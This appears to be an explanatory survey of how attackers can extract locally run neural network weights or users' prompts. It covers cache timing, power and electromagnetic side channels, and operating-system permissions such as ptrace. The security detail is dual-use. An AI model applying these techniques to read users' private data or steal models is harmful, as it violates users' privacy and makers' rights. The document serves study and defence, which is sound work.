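# Neural networks on users' own computers: what an attacker with software access can observe

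## Who could attack a neural network on a user's computer, and what would they want?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from its weights, which are numbers fixed in training. Its architecture is the layout the weights fit into, meaning the layers, their types and sizes, and the connections between them. The weights and architecture together make up the model. Most people used to reach large models only through a company's servers, but free tools such as LM Studio, Ollama and llama.cpp now let them run one on an ordinary laptop. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama, 2026) describes the appeal as the prompt never travelling to a cloud provider. Software vendors also ship networks inside their applications, partly for speed and partly to spend less on servers.

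In all these cases, the machine is an end host, meaning a general-purpose computer or phone with an operating system that runs many programs at once. It holds someone else's model and the user's private text, along with any other software the user has installed.

### Three parties and four secrets

The model's maker, who trained the network, may want to keep it secret, and the machine's user may want to keep the text, sound or pictures they feed it private. Other software also runs on the machine. A program that runs alongside the network without administrator rights is called a co-resident program, and its author may be unknown to both the maker and the user.

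An attacker may want the maker's architecture and weights, or the user's inputs and outputs. The weights are expensive to produce, since developing a model may cost millions of dollars (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025, *TZ-LLM*). The architecture is worth less by itself, but knowing it saves an imitator much guesswork. The user's outputs can be as sensitive as the inputs. For example, a summary of a medical letter repeats most of the letter's important information.

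One laptop will serve as the example throughout. Its owner knows the administrator password and has installed three things:

- A paid transcription application contains a closed network, which the vendor ships as an encrypted file. This is ordinary practice; Apple's *Encrypting a Model in Your App* tells developers how to have a built-in model encrypted when they compile the application.
- An open-weight chatbot, whose weights anyone may download, runs on a local server. The owner uses it to draft letters to a lawyer.
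- A code editor has a plug-in from an author the owner knows nothing about.

A plug-in can do more than it appears to. According to Visual Studio Code's *Extension runtime security*, the component that runs the editor's extensions has the same permissions as the editor itself. Outsiders can also exploit a plug-in whose author meant no harm. ITPro's *Millions of developers could be impacted by flaws in Visual Studio Code* describes flaws in extensions with more than 128 million combined downloads that could let outsiders take local files and run their own code.

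The owner has a motive to extract the transcription network, for instance to use it without a licence, but no motive to steal the chatbot, which is free. Whoever controls the plug-in also has little use for the chatbot's weights, but has a reason to read the letters to the lawyer and might also want the transcription network.

### How the model runs

A model file is mostly a long list of weights. Ibrahim and colleagues worked with four models of 4 to 14 billion weights, in files of 2.8 to 9.1 GB. That is between five and six bits per weight, because the people who prepared the files had rounded the weights to save space, a step called quantisation.

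To start a model, a program reads the file's description of the architecture, reserves memory and copies the weights in from storage, decrypting them on the way if the vendor encrypted them. When Wang and colleagues timed these steps for an 8 GB model on an Arm development board, the whole start took 11.6 seconds, including 0.9 seconds for decryption. Encrypting the file therefore adds little time, but it protects the weights only in storage. Once the model is running, the weights are unencrypted in memory, because ordinary arithmetic doesn't work on encrypted numbers.

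On a laptop with a suitable graphics chip, the weights usually go to that chip, which does the heavy multiplication, while the main processor handles the text. A language model works on tokens, which are numbered words or pieces of words. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, and Meta's Llama 3 has about 128,000. The processor turns the prompt into token numbers, the model computes the number of the next token, and the processor looks up the matching characters in a table and sends them to the screen. The last two steps repeat for each new token. The processor therefore handles every word of the answer, even when it holds none of the weights. *Detokenization Leaks* (Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues, 2026) describes this division of labour in detail.

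The chatbot on the example laptop runs as a local server, a background program that keeps the model loaded and answers requests from other programs. Ollama's server listens by default on port 11434 at 127.0.0.1, the address a computer uses to reach itself. Other computers cannot reach the server at that address, although Ibrahim and colleagues counted 32,723 Ollama servers open to the internet on 4 July 2026. Programs on the laptop can reach it, so the plug-in can send the chatbot a prompt and read the reply. The plug-in can therefore make the model produce text of the attacker's choosing and watch how the laptop behaves meanwhile, but this access does not reveal the owner's conversations.

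### What keeps programs apart

Each running program is a process, and the operating system gives each process its own view of memory. This is called process isolation. The chatbot's data has no address in the plug-in's view, so the plug-in normally cannot read the letters directly from the chatbot's memory.

An ordinary program has the rights of the user account that started it. The administrator (root on Linux) controls the operating system and is usually the machine's owner. An administrator can override the isolation that applies to ordinary programs, though the exact permissions differ between systems.

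An enclave, more generally called a trusted execution environment (TEE), is an area for storing data and running code that the processor shields even from the administrator. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) names Intel SGX and Arm TrustZone as examples. Common enclaves have too little memory and are too slow to run a whole large language model, so many designs put only part of the model inside. Enclaves themselves also leak some information.

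### Two threat models

A threat model is a description of who the attacker is, what they want, what they can do and what they know beforehand. Two threat models with little in common cover most of what can go wrong on the example laptop.

In the administrator threat model, the computer's owner tries to obtain the maker's transcription network. In the clearest version, from Zhou and colleagues, the attacker "fully controls the device", records everything that passes between the enclave and the rest of the machine, and knows which public model the maker started from. The attacker does not need to recover every weight exactly, because a copy that performs about as well is enough. *LoREnc* (2026), a proposal for encrypting part of a model's weights, likewise assumes that anyone holding the device can readily inspect its memory. Process isolation does not stop this attacker, so the maker must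 rely on encryption, scrambled weights, or an enclave for protection.

The person who owns or uses a device does not always have administrator rights on it. Phone owners do not start out with these rights. They get them by jailbreaking, and Wang and colleagues note that phones are prone to it. On a company laptop, the employer may hold the rights and could then read an employee's prompts without any special technique.

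In the co-resident threat model, the attacker has a program on the machine but no special rights, and usually wants the user's data. Weiss and colleagues assume a desktop application or editor plug-in whose author wants to reconstruct the chatbot's answers. Hadad and Guri (2026), in *Shape and Substance*, assume a program under the user's own account whose author wants to know what kind of images the user is showing to a local model. They argue that such an attacker would rely on indirect evidence, rather than capture the screen or read memory, because modern operating systems block direct access but leave the effects of the computation observable. These effects can form a side channel, which leaks information through how a computation runs (its time, power or memory use) rather than through its output.

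That reply depends on how well the blocking works. Ibrahim and colleagues assume nearly the same attacker, an unprivileged process under the same account, and examine whether prompts remain readable in the server's memory or in files that the chat application has left on disk. Hadad and Guri assume the attacker has no such access. Which of them describes the example laptop better depends on system settings and on how carefully the chat application stores its history. If the plug-in can open a file containing last week's conversations, it doesn't need a side channel to learn what they said.

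A co-resident program may also try to steal the maker's model. This attacker has the same goal as the owner but only a plug-in's access, and papers most often fail to distinguish the two attackers in this case. Wang and colleagues write of "a curious user or a malicious application" that may compromise the phone's operating system to steal the model. Grouping them is harmless for their design, since either attacker ends up controlling the system. But a reader could conclude that any application can take the weights, when the hard part for an application is getting that control. *SecureInfer* (2025), a design that splits a model between an enclave and a graphics chip, assumes an attacker with user-level access who can query the model. It also aims to stop extraction from memory, which takes more than user-level access where isolation holds. Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting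 On-Device AI Inference*, a review of 61 papers, count cache timing among "physical attacks" and let software on the same device satisfy the requirement of physical access. That puts an editor plug-in in the same class as a person holding a probe to the circuit board. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to systems built on language models, does separate the two attackers, listing reverse engineering of a locally run model separately from malware that steals what the user typed.

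The separation matters for judging results. Suppose an experiment recovers a network's architecture from timing measurements. If the measurements needed administrator rights, the attacker could probably have read the architecture directly from memory, so the result matters only where an enclave prevents that. If an unprivileged plug-in could have made the measurements, the same result is a real gain for the attacker. Defences do not transfer between cases either. For example, encrypting the transcription network does not protect the letters to the lawyer.

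Two related problems fall outside both threat models. In the first, an attacker imitates a model by sending it many queries and training a substitute on the replies. This does not require sharing a machine with the model, so it also works against a distant cloud service. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) covers it at length. In the second, an attacker uses a malicious model file to attack the user who loads it.

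### Watching the cache

Many side channels in the co-resident threat model run through the processor's cache. Because main memory is slow, processors keep copies of recently used data in small, fast caches. *Efficient Cache Attacks on AES, and Countermeasures* (Tromer, Osvik and Shamir, 2009) gives about 0.3 nanoseconds for a read from the innermost cache and 50 to 150 nanoseconds for a wait for main memory. There are typically three levels of cache. Each core (one of the processor's independent computing units) has its own first two levels, and all cores share the last.

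Programs share these caches even though they do not share memory. Isolation still prevents the plug-in from reading the chatbot's data in the cache, but the plug-in can time its own reads, and those times depend on what the chatbot has been doing. Data moves in and out of the cache in blocks called lines, typically 64 bytes long, so an observer learns at best which line a program used, not which byte.

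Flush+Reload, which Yarom and Falkner (2014) introduced in *FLUSH+RELOAD*, requires memory that the attacker and victim share. Operating systems routinely create such memory by keeping one read-only copy of a library's code for the programs that use it. The attacker removes one line of that copy from all the caches, waits a moment, and then times a read of the same line. The read is fast if another program fetched the line during the wait, and slow if no program used it and it had to come from main memory.

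On a desktop with an Intel i5-3470 processor, Yarom and Falkner measured 44 clock cycles for nearly all reads from the innermost cache and 270 to 290 for over 98% of reads from main memory. A line that the victim has just fetched is in the last-level cache, which adds 22 to 39 cycles to the innermost-cache time, so reading it should take roughly 66 to 83. Yarom and Falkner set the threshold between cache and memory reads at 120 cycles. If the plug-in monitors the library code that turns the chatbot's token numbers into text, and four successive readings are 281, 276, 74 and 284 cycles, then the code ran during the wait before the third reading. This reveals that the chatbot produced a token during that wait, but not which token, because the same code handles all of them.

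The method misses an event when the victim's read coincides with the attacker's own. Waiting longer between reads makes this rarer but makes the timing less precise. Yarom and Falkner attacked an encryption program running under the same operating system and recovered, on average, 98.7% of the secret key's bits from a single operation, on lab machines that were otherwise idle. The attacker needed no elevated rights, and did not need to run on the victim's core, because all cores share the last-level cache. The method works only on memory that the attacker and victim share, which by default includes library code but not the owner's prompt, because the prompt is in the chatbot's private memory.

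Prime+Probe does not require that condition. It relies on each piece of memory having only a few places it can go in the cache. A cache has S sets, each with room for W lines of B bytes. According to Tromer and colleagues, the line that starts at address a belongs to set ⌊a/B⌋ mod S. The test laptop of Weiss and colleagues has a 32 KB innermost cache with eight lines per set. With 64-byte lines, that makes 32,768 / (64 × 8) = 64 sets. Address 74,304 belongs to set 9, because 74,304 / 64 = 1,161, and 1,161 divided by 64 leaves a remainder of 9. Every address a multiple of 4,096 bytes away belongs to the same set.

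The attacker fills set 9 with eight of its own lines (the prime), lets the victim run, and then times how long it takes to reread them (the probe). If the victim used anything that belongs to set 9, it pushed out at least one of the attacker's lines. In round figures, reading a line takes 4 cycles if it is still in place and 14 if it must come from the next level. The probe therefore takes 8 × 4 = 32 cycles if nothing else used the set, and at least 7 × 4 + 14 = 42 if something did.

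The attacker has to detect a difference of only ten cycles, and every program on the core disturbs the same 64 sets. The attacker also has to share a core with the victim to watch the innermost cache. Weiss and colleagues assume simultaneous multithreading, a common feature that lets one core run two programs at once. If the table entries for Llama 3's 128,000 tokens are spread evenly over the 64 sets, even a perfect reading would only narrow each token to 2,000 candidates.

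Tromer and colleagues used Prime+Probe to extract a full disk-encryption key from a Linux system, with 800 writes to the disk, 65 milliseconds of measurement and 3 seconds of analysis. The key was the same in all 800 writes, so the noise averaged out. An attacker who wants to read a chatbot's answer can observe it only once and has to get the missing information from somewhere else. Weiss and colleagues use the regularities of language, training a second language model to choose among the candidate answers.

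## How does attacking a user's computer differ from attacking an embedded device?

Some of the best-known side-channel attacks on neural networks targeted embedded devices rather than laptops. Embedded devices are small dedicated computers that run one fixed task, such as the microcontroller in a fitness tracker. The attacker measures the chip from outside with laboratory equipment and can recover individual weights. These results are not good evidence about the chatbot on the example laptop, because the attacks depend on conditions that a plug-in cannot meet and that even the laptop's owner would find hard to arrange.

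### A probe, a chip and one program

*Leaky Nets* (Maji, Banerjee and Chandrakasan, 2021) uses the example of a fitness tracker containing a network that classifies the wearer's heart signal. Someone with physical access to the tracker can feed the network inputs of their choosing and record how much power the chip draws while it computes.

That person usually can't read the weights straight out of the tracker's memory. Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2019) explain in *CSI NN* that makers of confidential products block the debugging port and the commands that read the program back. An attacker can get around those blocks by measuring the device with a probe. On the example laptop, the administrator can read the weights from memory unless the maker uses an enclave, so the owner has much less reason to use a probe.

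The current a chip draws varies slightly with the data it handles. Maji and colleagues put a 10-ohm resistor in the supply line, which turns the current into a voltage, and recorded that voltage 250 million times a second. Batina and colleagues mechanically opened the chip's package to get a cleaner signal, then held a small antenna, called a near-field probe, close to the chip to pick up its electromagnetic field. Both methods produce a trace, which is a list of readings taken during one run of the network.

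Horváth, Lauret and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, reviewed the published physical attacks and found that they all assume an attacker who is close to hardware without countermeasures, can collect and analyse traces, and has an identical device to practise on. To recover weights, the attacker must also know the inputs, and must either know the architecture or recover it first.

The attacker uses a device identical to the target for the profiling phase, recording traces with known answers to learn how to interpret later ones. According to *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks* (Méndez Real and Salvador, 2021), the attacker has full control and knowledge of the system in this phase, and much less of both during the attack itself. Not every attack needs profiling, but it helps when the signal is weak.

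The device's simplicity also helps the attacker. A microcontroller runs its one program in the same order every time, so a given operation appears at nearly the same place in every trace. Maji and colleagues kept the chip's other units, such as its communication interfaces, idle during the calculation. They argue that this is realistic because a tracker would collect its data before running the network. They also used a signal that marked the start and end of the calculation. A commercial product may not provide one, in which case the attacker would have to locate the calculation in the trace.

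### How power readings reveal a weight

Batina and colleagues used correlation power analysis, a standard technique for breaking encryption chips that works the same way with an electromagnetic probe. Before each instruction, a microcontroller sets all the wires that carry data inside the chip to zero, so the power drawn rises with the number of ones in the next value. That number is the value's Hamming weight. For example, 21 is 10101 in binary and has a Hamming weight of 3.

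The network multiplies a known input x by a secret weight w. The attacker runs the network with many different inputs and records a power trace each time. They then guess a value for w, calculate the product for every input, and count the ones in each product's binary form to predict the power level in each trace. They repeat this for every other possible value of w and keep the one whose predictions have the highest correlation with the recorded power levels.

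Suppose the secret weight is 3 and the attacker tries four inputs. The readings below are invented and in arbitrary units.

| Input | Product if w = 3 | Ones | Product if w = 5 | Ones | Power reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 (11) | 2 | 5 (101) | 2 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 15 (1111) | 4 | 25 (11001) | 3 | 3.9 |
| 7 | 21 (10101) | 3 | 35 (100011) | 3 | 3.2 |
| 11 | 33 (100001) | 2 | 55 (110111) | 5 | 1.8 |

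The correlation is 0.98 for a guess of 3 and −0.34 for a guess of 5, so the attacker rejects 5. But a guess of 6 would give the same correlation as 3, because doubling a binary number shifts its digits without changing the number of ones. The attacker needs more information to tell such guesses apart.

Real weights are usually fractions. The common 32-bit format stores a sign, an exponent that sets the scale, and a 23-bit fraction that holds the digits. Batina and colleagues recovered these parts separately, and limited the number of guesses by assuming that the weight lay between −5 and 5 and needed only two decimal places. They used 1,000 traces for each experiment on an 8-bit microcontroller. In one case they recovered 0.890625 when the true weight was 0.89. A network still works with slightly wrong weights, whereas an encryption key with a single wrong bit is useless.

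Once the attacker has every weight in the first layer, they can calculate that layer's output, which is the input to the second. They then repeat the procedure for each later layer, and the work grows in proportion to the number of weights.

### What the microcontroller attacks recovered

Batina and colleagues did not assume that the attacker knew the architecture. They could count the neurons in small networks from a trace, because each neuron appears as a run of multiplications followed by an activation function (the step that transforms a neuron's sum before passing it on). The time this step took showed which function the network used. On the 8-bit chip, ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, averaged about 6 microseconds, while sigmoid and tanh took over 180 and softmax over 800. To find the boundaries between layers, the attacker tested whether a neuron's multiplications correlated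 better with the network's inputs or with the outputs of neurons already recovered.

The larger experiments used a 32-bit Arm microcontroller running at 84 MHz. One network recognised handwritten digits and had four hidden layers of 200 neurons each, with about 279,000 weights in total. The original classified 98.16% of test images correctly, and the attacker's copy 98.15%. For a small image-recognition network, the figures were 78.47% and 78.11%, and the attacker needed 10,000 to 50,000 traces to distinguish a correct weight from the wrong ones, depending on which step of the calculation they targeted.

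Horváth and colleagues are more sceptical about what such results imply. They write that most work recovers only the first layer, often just the nine weights of one small filter, and then assumes that the rest can be recovered too. They cite *CSI NN* as a source of this assumption, although Batina and colleagues themselves report recovering the parameters of whole networks. The disagreement matters because errors accumulate, as a wrong weight in one layer gives wrong predictions for the next. Horváth and colleagues simulated this by adding random errors to the weights of larger image networks. MobileNet, a network for small devices, kept its accuracy above 77.8% only if the recovered weights had a correlation of more than 0.9994 with the true ones. The best extraction accuracy they knew of was 99.75%. The larger DenseNet-121 needed only about 99.7%, so size alone does not determine how accurate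 the weights must be. Coqueret and Sentieys (2023), in *When Side-Channel Attacks Break the Black-Box Property of Embedded Artificial Intelligence*, also note doubts about whether weight theft is practical for complex networks in real use.

Maji and colleagues avoided almost all of the statistical analysis by measuring time. On their microcontrollers, ReLU took longer for a negative number than for a positive one. The attacker sets all but one of a neuron's inputs to zero, raises the remaining input step by step from 0 to 255, and looks for the value at which the timing changes.

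In one of their examples, the neuron has a weight of −7 and a bias (an added constant) of 108. The sum is 108 − 7 × 15 = 3 at an input of 15 and 108 − 7 × 16 = −4 at an input of 16, so the timing changes at 16. With a weight of −6 it would change at 18, and with a weight of −8 at 14. The attacker finds the bias by looking for the one value that fits the change points of several inputs. With this and related methods, Maji and colleagues recovered a two-layer digit-recognition network exactly when its weights were whole numbers, and to within 1% when they were fractions. They also recovered some of the images the network was processing, which is the threat to the tracker's wearer.

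Both attacks settled for approximate fractional weights. Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026), in *Guess My Weight*, recovered all 32 bits of one, using a profiling phase. They recorded 50,000 traces from a board whose weights they had set at random, and sorted the traces by the number of ones in the product of the input and the first weight. For each number of ones they learned the typical power readings at five moments of the calculation. In the attack proper they scored each candidate weight w by how well it explained the new traces:

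L(w) = Σ log p(tᵢ | cᵢ(w))

Here tᵢ stands for the five readings in trace i, and cᵢ(w) is the number of ones the product would have if w were correct. The attacker chooses the candidate with the highest total.

A 32-bit weight has over four billion possible values, so the search went in stages. It tried 40,001 values between −2 and 2, refined the best six, and then tested 22,550 exact values near the leading one, including values that were hard to distinguish from it. These look-alikes made the search difficult because the true weight was 1.43, and the best six included a half, a quarter, an eighth and a sixteenth of it, as well as its negative. A single trace carried little information, because the noise was two to three times the difference between neighbouring classes. The attack succeeded 64% of the time with 38 traces, 99% with 171, and every time with 263 or more.

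However, the target network had only 67 weights, in layers of 7, 5, 4 and 3 neurons. The smallest of the four local chatbots that Ibrahim and colleagues tested has about 60 million times as many. Fillo and colleagues recovered one of the 67 weights, and it was the most convenient one to attack because the attacker directly sets the input it multiplies. They also profiled and attacked the same physical board, and leave open whether the profile would work on another.

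### Measuring a desktop graphics card

Physical attacks can also target users' computers. In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021) placed a $3 magnetic sensor within millimetres of the power cable of a desktop computer's graphics card, without running any code of their own on the victim's machine. The card finishes one step of the network before it starts the next, and its power use drops sharply in between, so the steps are visible in the signal. They trained one network on signals from 500 known architectures to label each step, and other networks to estimate settings such as layer sizes.

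The method exactly reproduced the sequence of steps for 40 of the 64 unseen architectures it was tested on. It also worked when trained on one GTX 1080 card and used to attack another in a different computer. It did worse across different models of card, particularly when trained on newer cards and used on an older one.

Maia and colleagues recovered only the architecture. The signal depended on the kind of operation and the amount of data, but not on the values. The sensor took about 47,000 readings a second, so a graphics chip running at 1.5 GHz would go through roughly 30,000 clock cycles between readings. Their copies of well-known image networks reportedly performed almost as well as the originals because the team retrained them on the same data. An attacker without the maker's training data would still lack the most expensive part. The attack also required the card to be busy, which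 for ordinary photographs meant processing 64 to 96 images at a time.

In *CLAIRVOYANCE*, Liang, Zhan and colleagues tested whether an attacker could observe a neural network from outside the room. The memory clock of an Nvidia RTX 2080 card emits a radio signal at about 1,700 MHz, whose strength varies as the chip reads and writes its memory. With an antenna two metres away, and then through a 16 cm drywall partition, they could recognise the main layers of two standard image networks by eye. They could also estimate the settings of the convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, from how long each took to run. They describe the work as preliminary. Short steps such as ReLU were hard to tell apart, images of 28 × 28 pixels gave too little signal, and the method cannot recover weights.

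*Kraken* (2026) has a more ambitious goal, recovering a language model's weights from a distance. It assumes that a developer has adapted a public model by adding a small set of new weights (a technique called LoRA) and that the attacker has already identified the public model. The attacker then needs to recover only the added weights. If the whole model were secret, they would need to recover all of its weights. *Kraken* also explains that probing a graphics chip up close is awkward because the attacker may have to remove the heatsink, and the chip may then overheat and shut down.

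### What changes for software on the laptop

The plug-in on the example laptop has no sensor, cable or antenna. The table compares its position with that of an attacker holding a probe to a microcontroller.

| | Probe on an embedded device | Co-resident program on an end host |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Device in hand, sometimes with the chip's package open | Ordinary user rights, no contact with the hardware |
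| Sampling rate | 29 to 500 million readings a second in the experiments above | About one cache reading per few hundred clock cycles |
| Noise | One program, other units idle | Many programs, changing clock speeds, interruptions by the operating system |
| Parallel execution | One multiplication at a time | Many at once, across several cores or a graphics chip |
| Model size | 67 to about 279,000 weights | 4 to 14 billion weights for the chatbots above |
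| Repetition | Any input, as often as the attacker likes | Own queries yes, the user's private prompts no |
| Victims | One device per set-up | Every machine where someone installs the program |
| Traces left behind | Perhaps a damaged package, but no software | Installed code and unusual processor activity |

An attacker largely can't copy the microcontroller method on a desktop computer, because software readings are too slow and the processor does many calculations at once. Fillo and colleagues took four readings in every clock cycle of their chip while it worked on a single multiplication. A Flush+Reload reading takes up to 290 cycles when the data comes from main memory. In that time, a desktop core that multiplies eight numbers per cycle performs more than 2,000 multiplications. The attacker learns that a piece of code ran, but nothing about any individual multiplication. Parallel hardware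 also makes readings from a physical probe harder to interpret. Horváth and colleagues note that an attacker can count a network's layers in the traces of a less powerful processor, but often not in those of a graphics chip.

Averaging 100 traces reduces random noise about tenfold, but an attacker can do this only for a secret that stays the same, like the disk-encryption key that Tromer and colleagues extracted. Weights also stay the same, so a plug-in can run the chatbot repeatedly and average the traces. The attacker can't repeat measurements of the owner's letters in this way. The same limit applies on embedded devices, where Horváth and colleagues point out that an attacker usually gets only one trace of any given input, such as a frame from a security camera.

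The number of victims an attacker can reach also matters more for stealing private prompts than for stealing a product's weights. Every copy of the product contains the same network, so a thief who wants the weights needs to open only one device, and spending ten days on it in a laboratory may be worthwhile. Measuring one person's device doesn't help reveal another person's prompts, so an attacker who wants prompts would have to bring equipment to each device. A popular plug-in, however, runs on all its users' machines at once. Physical measurement is therefore better suited to stealing models, and software to spying on users, even though each software reading is much poorer.

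Neither physical nor software attacks are always easier to hide. An owner who probes their own device has nobody to hide from, and an antenna behind a wall leaves nothing on the victim's computer, but a sensor on a colleague's power cable is visible to anyone who looks inside the case. An ordinary user is unlikely to notice a plug-in, but its code has to be on the victim's disk, where a security company can examine it.

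### Leaks that depend on the chip

Even with equal access, an attack that works on one processor may fail on another. *A Review of Confidentiality Threats Against Embedded Neural Network Models* (Joud, Moëllic and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes a model as an abstract calculation from its implementations on a microcontroller, a computer's processor or a programmable chip. Side channels come from the implementation, so they can differ between these devices even when the calculation is the same.

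Maji and colleagues found such differences among their three microcontrollers. To recover an input image from a network that uses fractions, they relied partly on the time needed to convert a whole number into a fractional one. That time varied with the number on the 8-bit chip, hardly varied on the 32-bit Arm chip, and did not vary on the RISC-V chip. Division leaked timing information on the first two chips, which perform it in software, but not on the RISC-V chip, whose hardware divider always takes 32 cycles. The ReLU timing difference was present on all three.

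Multiplying by zero can be faster than other multiplications on many microcontrollers, but normally not on desktop processors. All three chips in *Leaky Nets* multiply fractional numbers with a software routine, and such a routine can finish early when one of the numbers is zero. An observer who can time the multiplications then learns which inputs are zero, which is enough to show the outline of a white digit on a black background. Desktop processors multiply these numbers with a hardware circuit that normally takes as long for zero as for any other ordinary number, so an attack that relies on this timing difference won't work on them.

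Software can bring the difference back. Maji and colleagues recovered recognisable digits from a network that saves energy by skipping multiplications by zero. A laptop program that skipped work in the same way could leak for the same reason. Software can also leave a chip's hardware unused. The chip that Fillo and colleagues attacked has hardware for multiplying fractional numbers, but they kept their tool's default setting, which uses a software routine instead. Predicting whether an attack will work therefore requires knowing how the developer compiled the program as well as which chip it runs on.

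### Opened laptops, single-board computers and phones

"Software access" describes the attacker, so either kind of machine can be attacked through software or physically. A laptop is an end host, but its owner can still open the case and attach the sensor that Maia and colleagues used. Software can also attack an embedded device if someone manages to run a program on it. Méndez Real and Salvador describe an intermediate case, which they call remote attacks, where a program reads the device's own power sensors and so obtains a physical measurement without anyone touching the hardware. Some end hosts also give programs energy readings, though these are far coarser than an oscilloscope's.

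Papers do not always make clear which kind of machine was attacked. The overview by Horváth and colleagues lists the platform for *CSI NN* as "CPU", but the chips were microcontrollers. A reader could take the label to mean that someone had used a probe to recover weights from a desktop processor.

Some single-board computers can be either end hosts or embedded devices. The Nvidia Jetson Nano, a small board with a graphics chip, counts as an end host because it runs Linux and many programs at once, but manufacturers also build such boards into products with one fixed task. *BarraCUDA* (2023) describes an attack on the weights of networks running on boards of this family. According to the survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), the attacker placed an electromagnetic probe near the graphics chip, knew the architecture, chose the inputs, and recorded about 15 million traces over ten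 days. The attack recovered weights and biases from convolutional layers. An attacker with a probe can therefore recover weights from a parallel graphics chip, but doing so takes much more work than on the 8-bit microcontroller, where Batina and colleagues needed 1,000 traces for a weight. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, because one set of traces can serve for many weights.

For the board's owner, the effort makes sense only if the maker has blocked the simpler route of reading memory. On a Jetson with an ordinary Linux installation, the owner is the administrator and can do this. If the same board is inside a sealed product, the owner may have no way to log in, and is then in much the same position as the person with the fitness tracker.

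Phones combine the two situations. A phone is an end host, and a malicious application on it has the same advantages and limits as the laptop's plug-in. But phone owners start out without administrator rights, so a probe would give them access they lack. Jailbreaking the phone would probably be less work, because a probe would have to measure a fast multicore processor running many programs inside a tightly packed case, which is much closer to the desktop experiments than to the microcontroller ones.

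## What can a program or user see at each level of rights?

The plug-in on the example laptop has neither a probe nor the administrator's password, so its rights determine what it can learn. A program can read some things directly, such as files, another program's memory or the screen, but it can only measure others. It can time its own work with a clock, as in the cache attacks above, or use telemetry. Telemetry is the set of readings that an operating system or driver offers to programs, such as processor load, energy use and counts of hardware events. It exists to supply battery menus and to help programmers find out why their code is slow. Vendors have withdrawn parts of it from ordinary programs, usually after researchers used it in an attack.

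### Web pages and phone applications

A web page has the fewest rights. The browser runs its code in a sandbox, a restricted environment without access to files, other programs' memory or most telemetry, and the page can capture the screen only if the user chooses to share it. Browser makers also made the clock available to pages coarser in 2018, after the Spectre attacks on processors. Chrome's clock now advances in steps of 100 microseconds, or 5 microseconds for pages that accept extra isolation. On the processor that Yarom and Falkner used, reads from cache and main memory differ by about 0.07 microseconds, so a 100-microsecond step is more than a thousand times too coarse to tell them apart directly. Researchers have built finer clocks by counting in a loop, but a page can still observe much less than an installed program.

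A local model server is a more direct target, because a web page can try to send requests to it at 127.0.0.1, the laptop's own address. Browsers normally hide the reply unless the server lists the page's site as permitted, and since late 2025 Chrome has also asked the user before letting a public site contact the local machine. Configuring the server to accept every site removes the first protection.

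Phone applications run natively, so they have better clocks than a web page, but they also run in a sandbox. Android gives each application its own Linux user account, which keeps it out of other applications' private files and memory. Recording the screen requires the user's consent. Android 8 also stopped ordinary applications from reading /proc/stat, the file where Linux reports processor load. They can still read the battery's current, but that figure covers the whole phone, including the screen and radio.

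### Programs under another account

If a second person with an account on the laptop runs a program while the owner uses the chatbot, that program cannot read the chatbot's memory or the owner's screen. It can open the owner's files only if their permissions allow other users to do so.

Another user account on the same computer can reach the chatbot's server, because all accounts on the machine share the address 127.0.0.1. It can also list the owner's running programs. On most Linux systems this list includes the full command that started each program, so if the owner types a prompt as part of the command, every account can read it while the program runs.

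The program also has a clock precise enough for cache attacks. On Linux it can read /proc/stat, which Hadad and Guri use for the part of their attack that needs only the duration of a busy period. Gao, Qiu and colleagues (2023) point out in *DeepTheft*, a study of stealing network architectures, that ordinary Linux users can also read the processor's clock frequency. The researchers could sample it about 1,000 times a second.

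### Programs under the owner's account

The plug-in is unprivileged, but on an ordinary Linux or Windows desktop it can still open almost any file that the owner can, including saved chats. Under X11, the older Linux display system, it can also record the screen and keystrokes. Wayland, the newer system, normally requires the user's permission before a program can capture the screen.

On Linux, a program can use a debugging facility called ptrace to attach to another program, inspect its memory and change how it runs. Under the traditional rule, a program may do this to any other program of the same account, unless the target has opted out. *Yama*, a page in the Linux kernel documentation, describes an optional module that tightens this rule. It illustrates the danger with the example of a compromised chat client that attaches to the user's browser or remote-login sessions to extract passwords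 and keys.

Yama has four modes. Mode 0 keeps the traditional rule. In mode 1, a program may attach only to programs it started or to programs that have named it as a permitted debugger. In mode 2, only programs with an administrator's debugging right may attach to others. Mode 3 forbids attaching altogether, and nobody can undo that setting without restarting the machine.

Ubuntu uses mode 1 by default, and Fedora uses mode 0. If the example laptop runs Fedora, the plug-in can read the letters to the lawyer directly from the chatbot's memory, but on Ubuntu it can do this only if it launched the chatbot. Some editor plug-ins launch their own model server, and mode 1 does not protect that server's memory from the plug-in.

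Windows controls access using both the account and an integrity level, a label that separates, for example, a browser's sandboxed parts from ordinary programs. By default, a program can read the memory of another program under the same account unless the other program has a higher level. The plug-in and the chatbot would normally have the same level.

The plug-in crosses no security boundary when it reads the chatbot's memory, although Microsoft lists the separation between processes as one. The list is in *Microsoft Security Servicing Criteria for Windows*, which explains which weaknesses Microsoft intends to fix with a security update. The process boundary stops an *unauthorised* process from reaching another's code or data, but Windows authorises programs running under the same account by default. The list also covers the separation between users, between the kernel and ordinary programs,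 between virtual machines, and around the browser and the sandbox for packaged applications. It leaves out the step from administrator to kernel because Microsoft counts administrators as part of the trusted base of the system.

macOS places stricter limits on programs running under the same account. Other programs normally cannot inspect a program built for release, and the system asks for the user's consent before a program records the screen or opens folders such as Documents. Plug-ins run with the permissions of their editor, so consent given to an editor can extend to them.

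### Administrators and the kernel

An administrator can open every account's files and, on an ordinary Linux system, every program's memory. They can also change the settings that restrict everyone else, so restricting telemetry does little to stop them. On macOS, an administrator cannot inspect some protected programs until someone switches off System Integrity Protection, which requires restarting the computer in a special mode. Windows also blocks an administrator's ordinary requests to inspect protected processes.

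Code running in the kernel, the core of the operating system, controls the tables that define each program's view of memory, reads the processor's internal registers directly and manages the graphics chip through its driver. Linux administrators can often load their own code into the kernel, although some systems accept only signed code. Kernel code can access everything except hardware-protected areas, such as enclaves, and memory that a hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) withholds.

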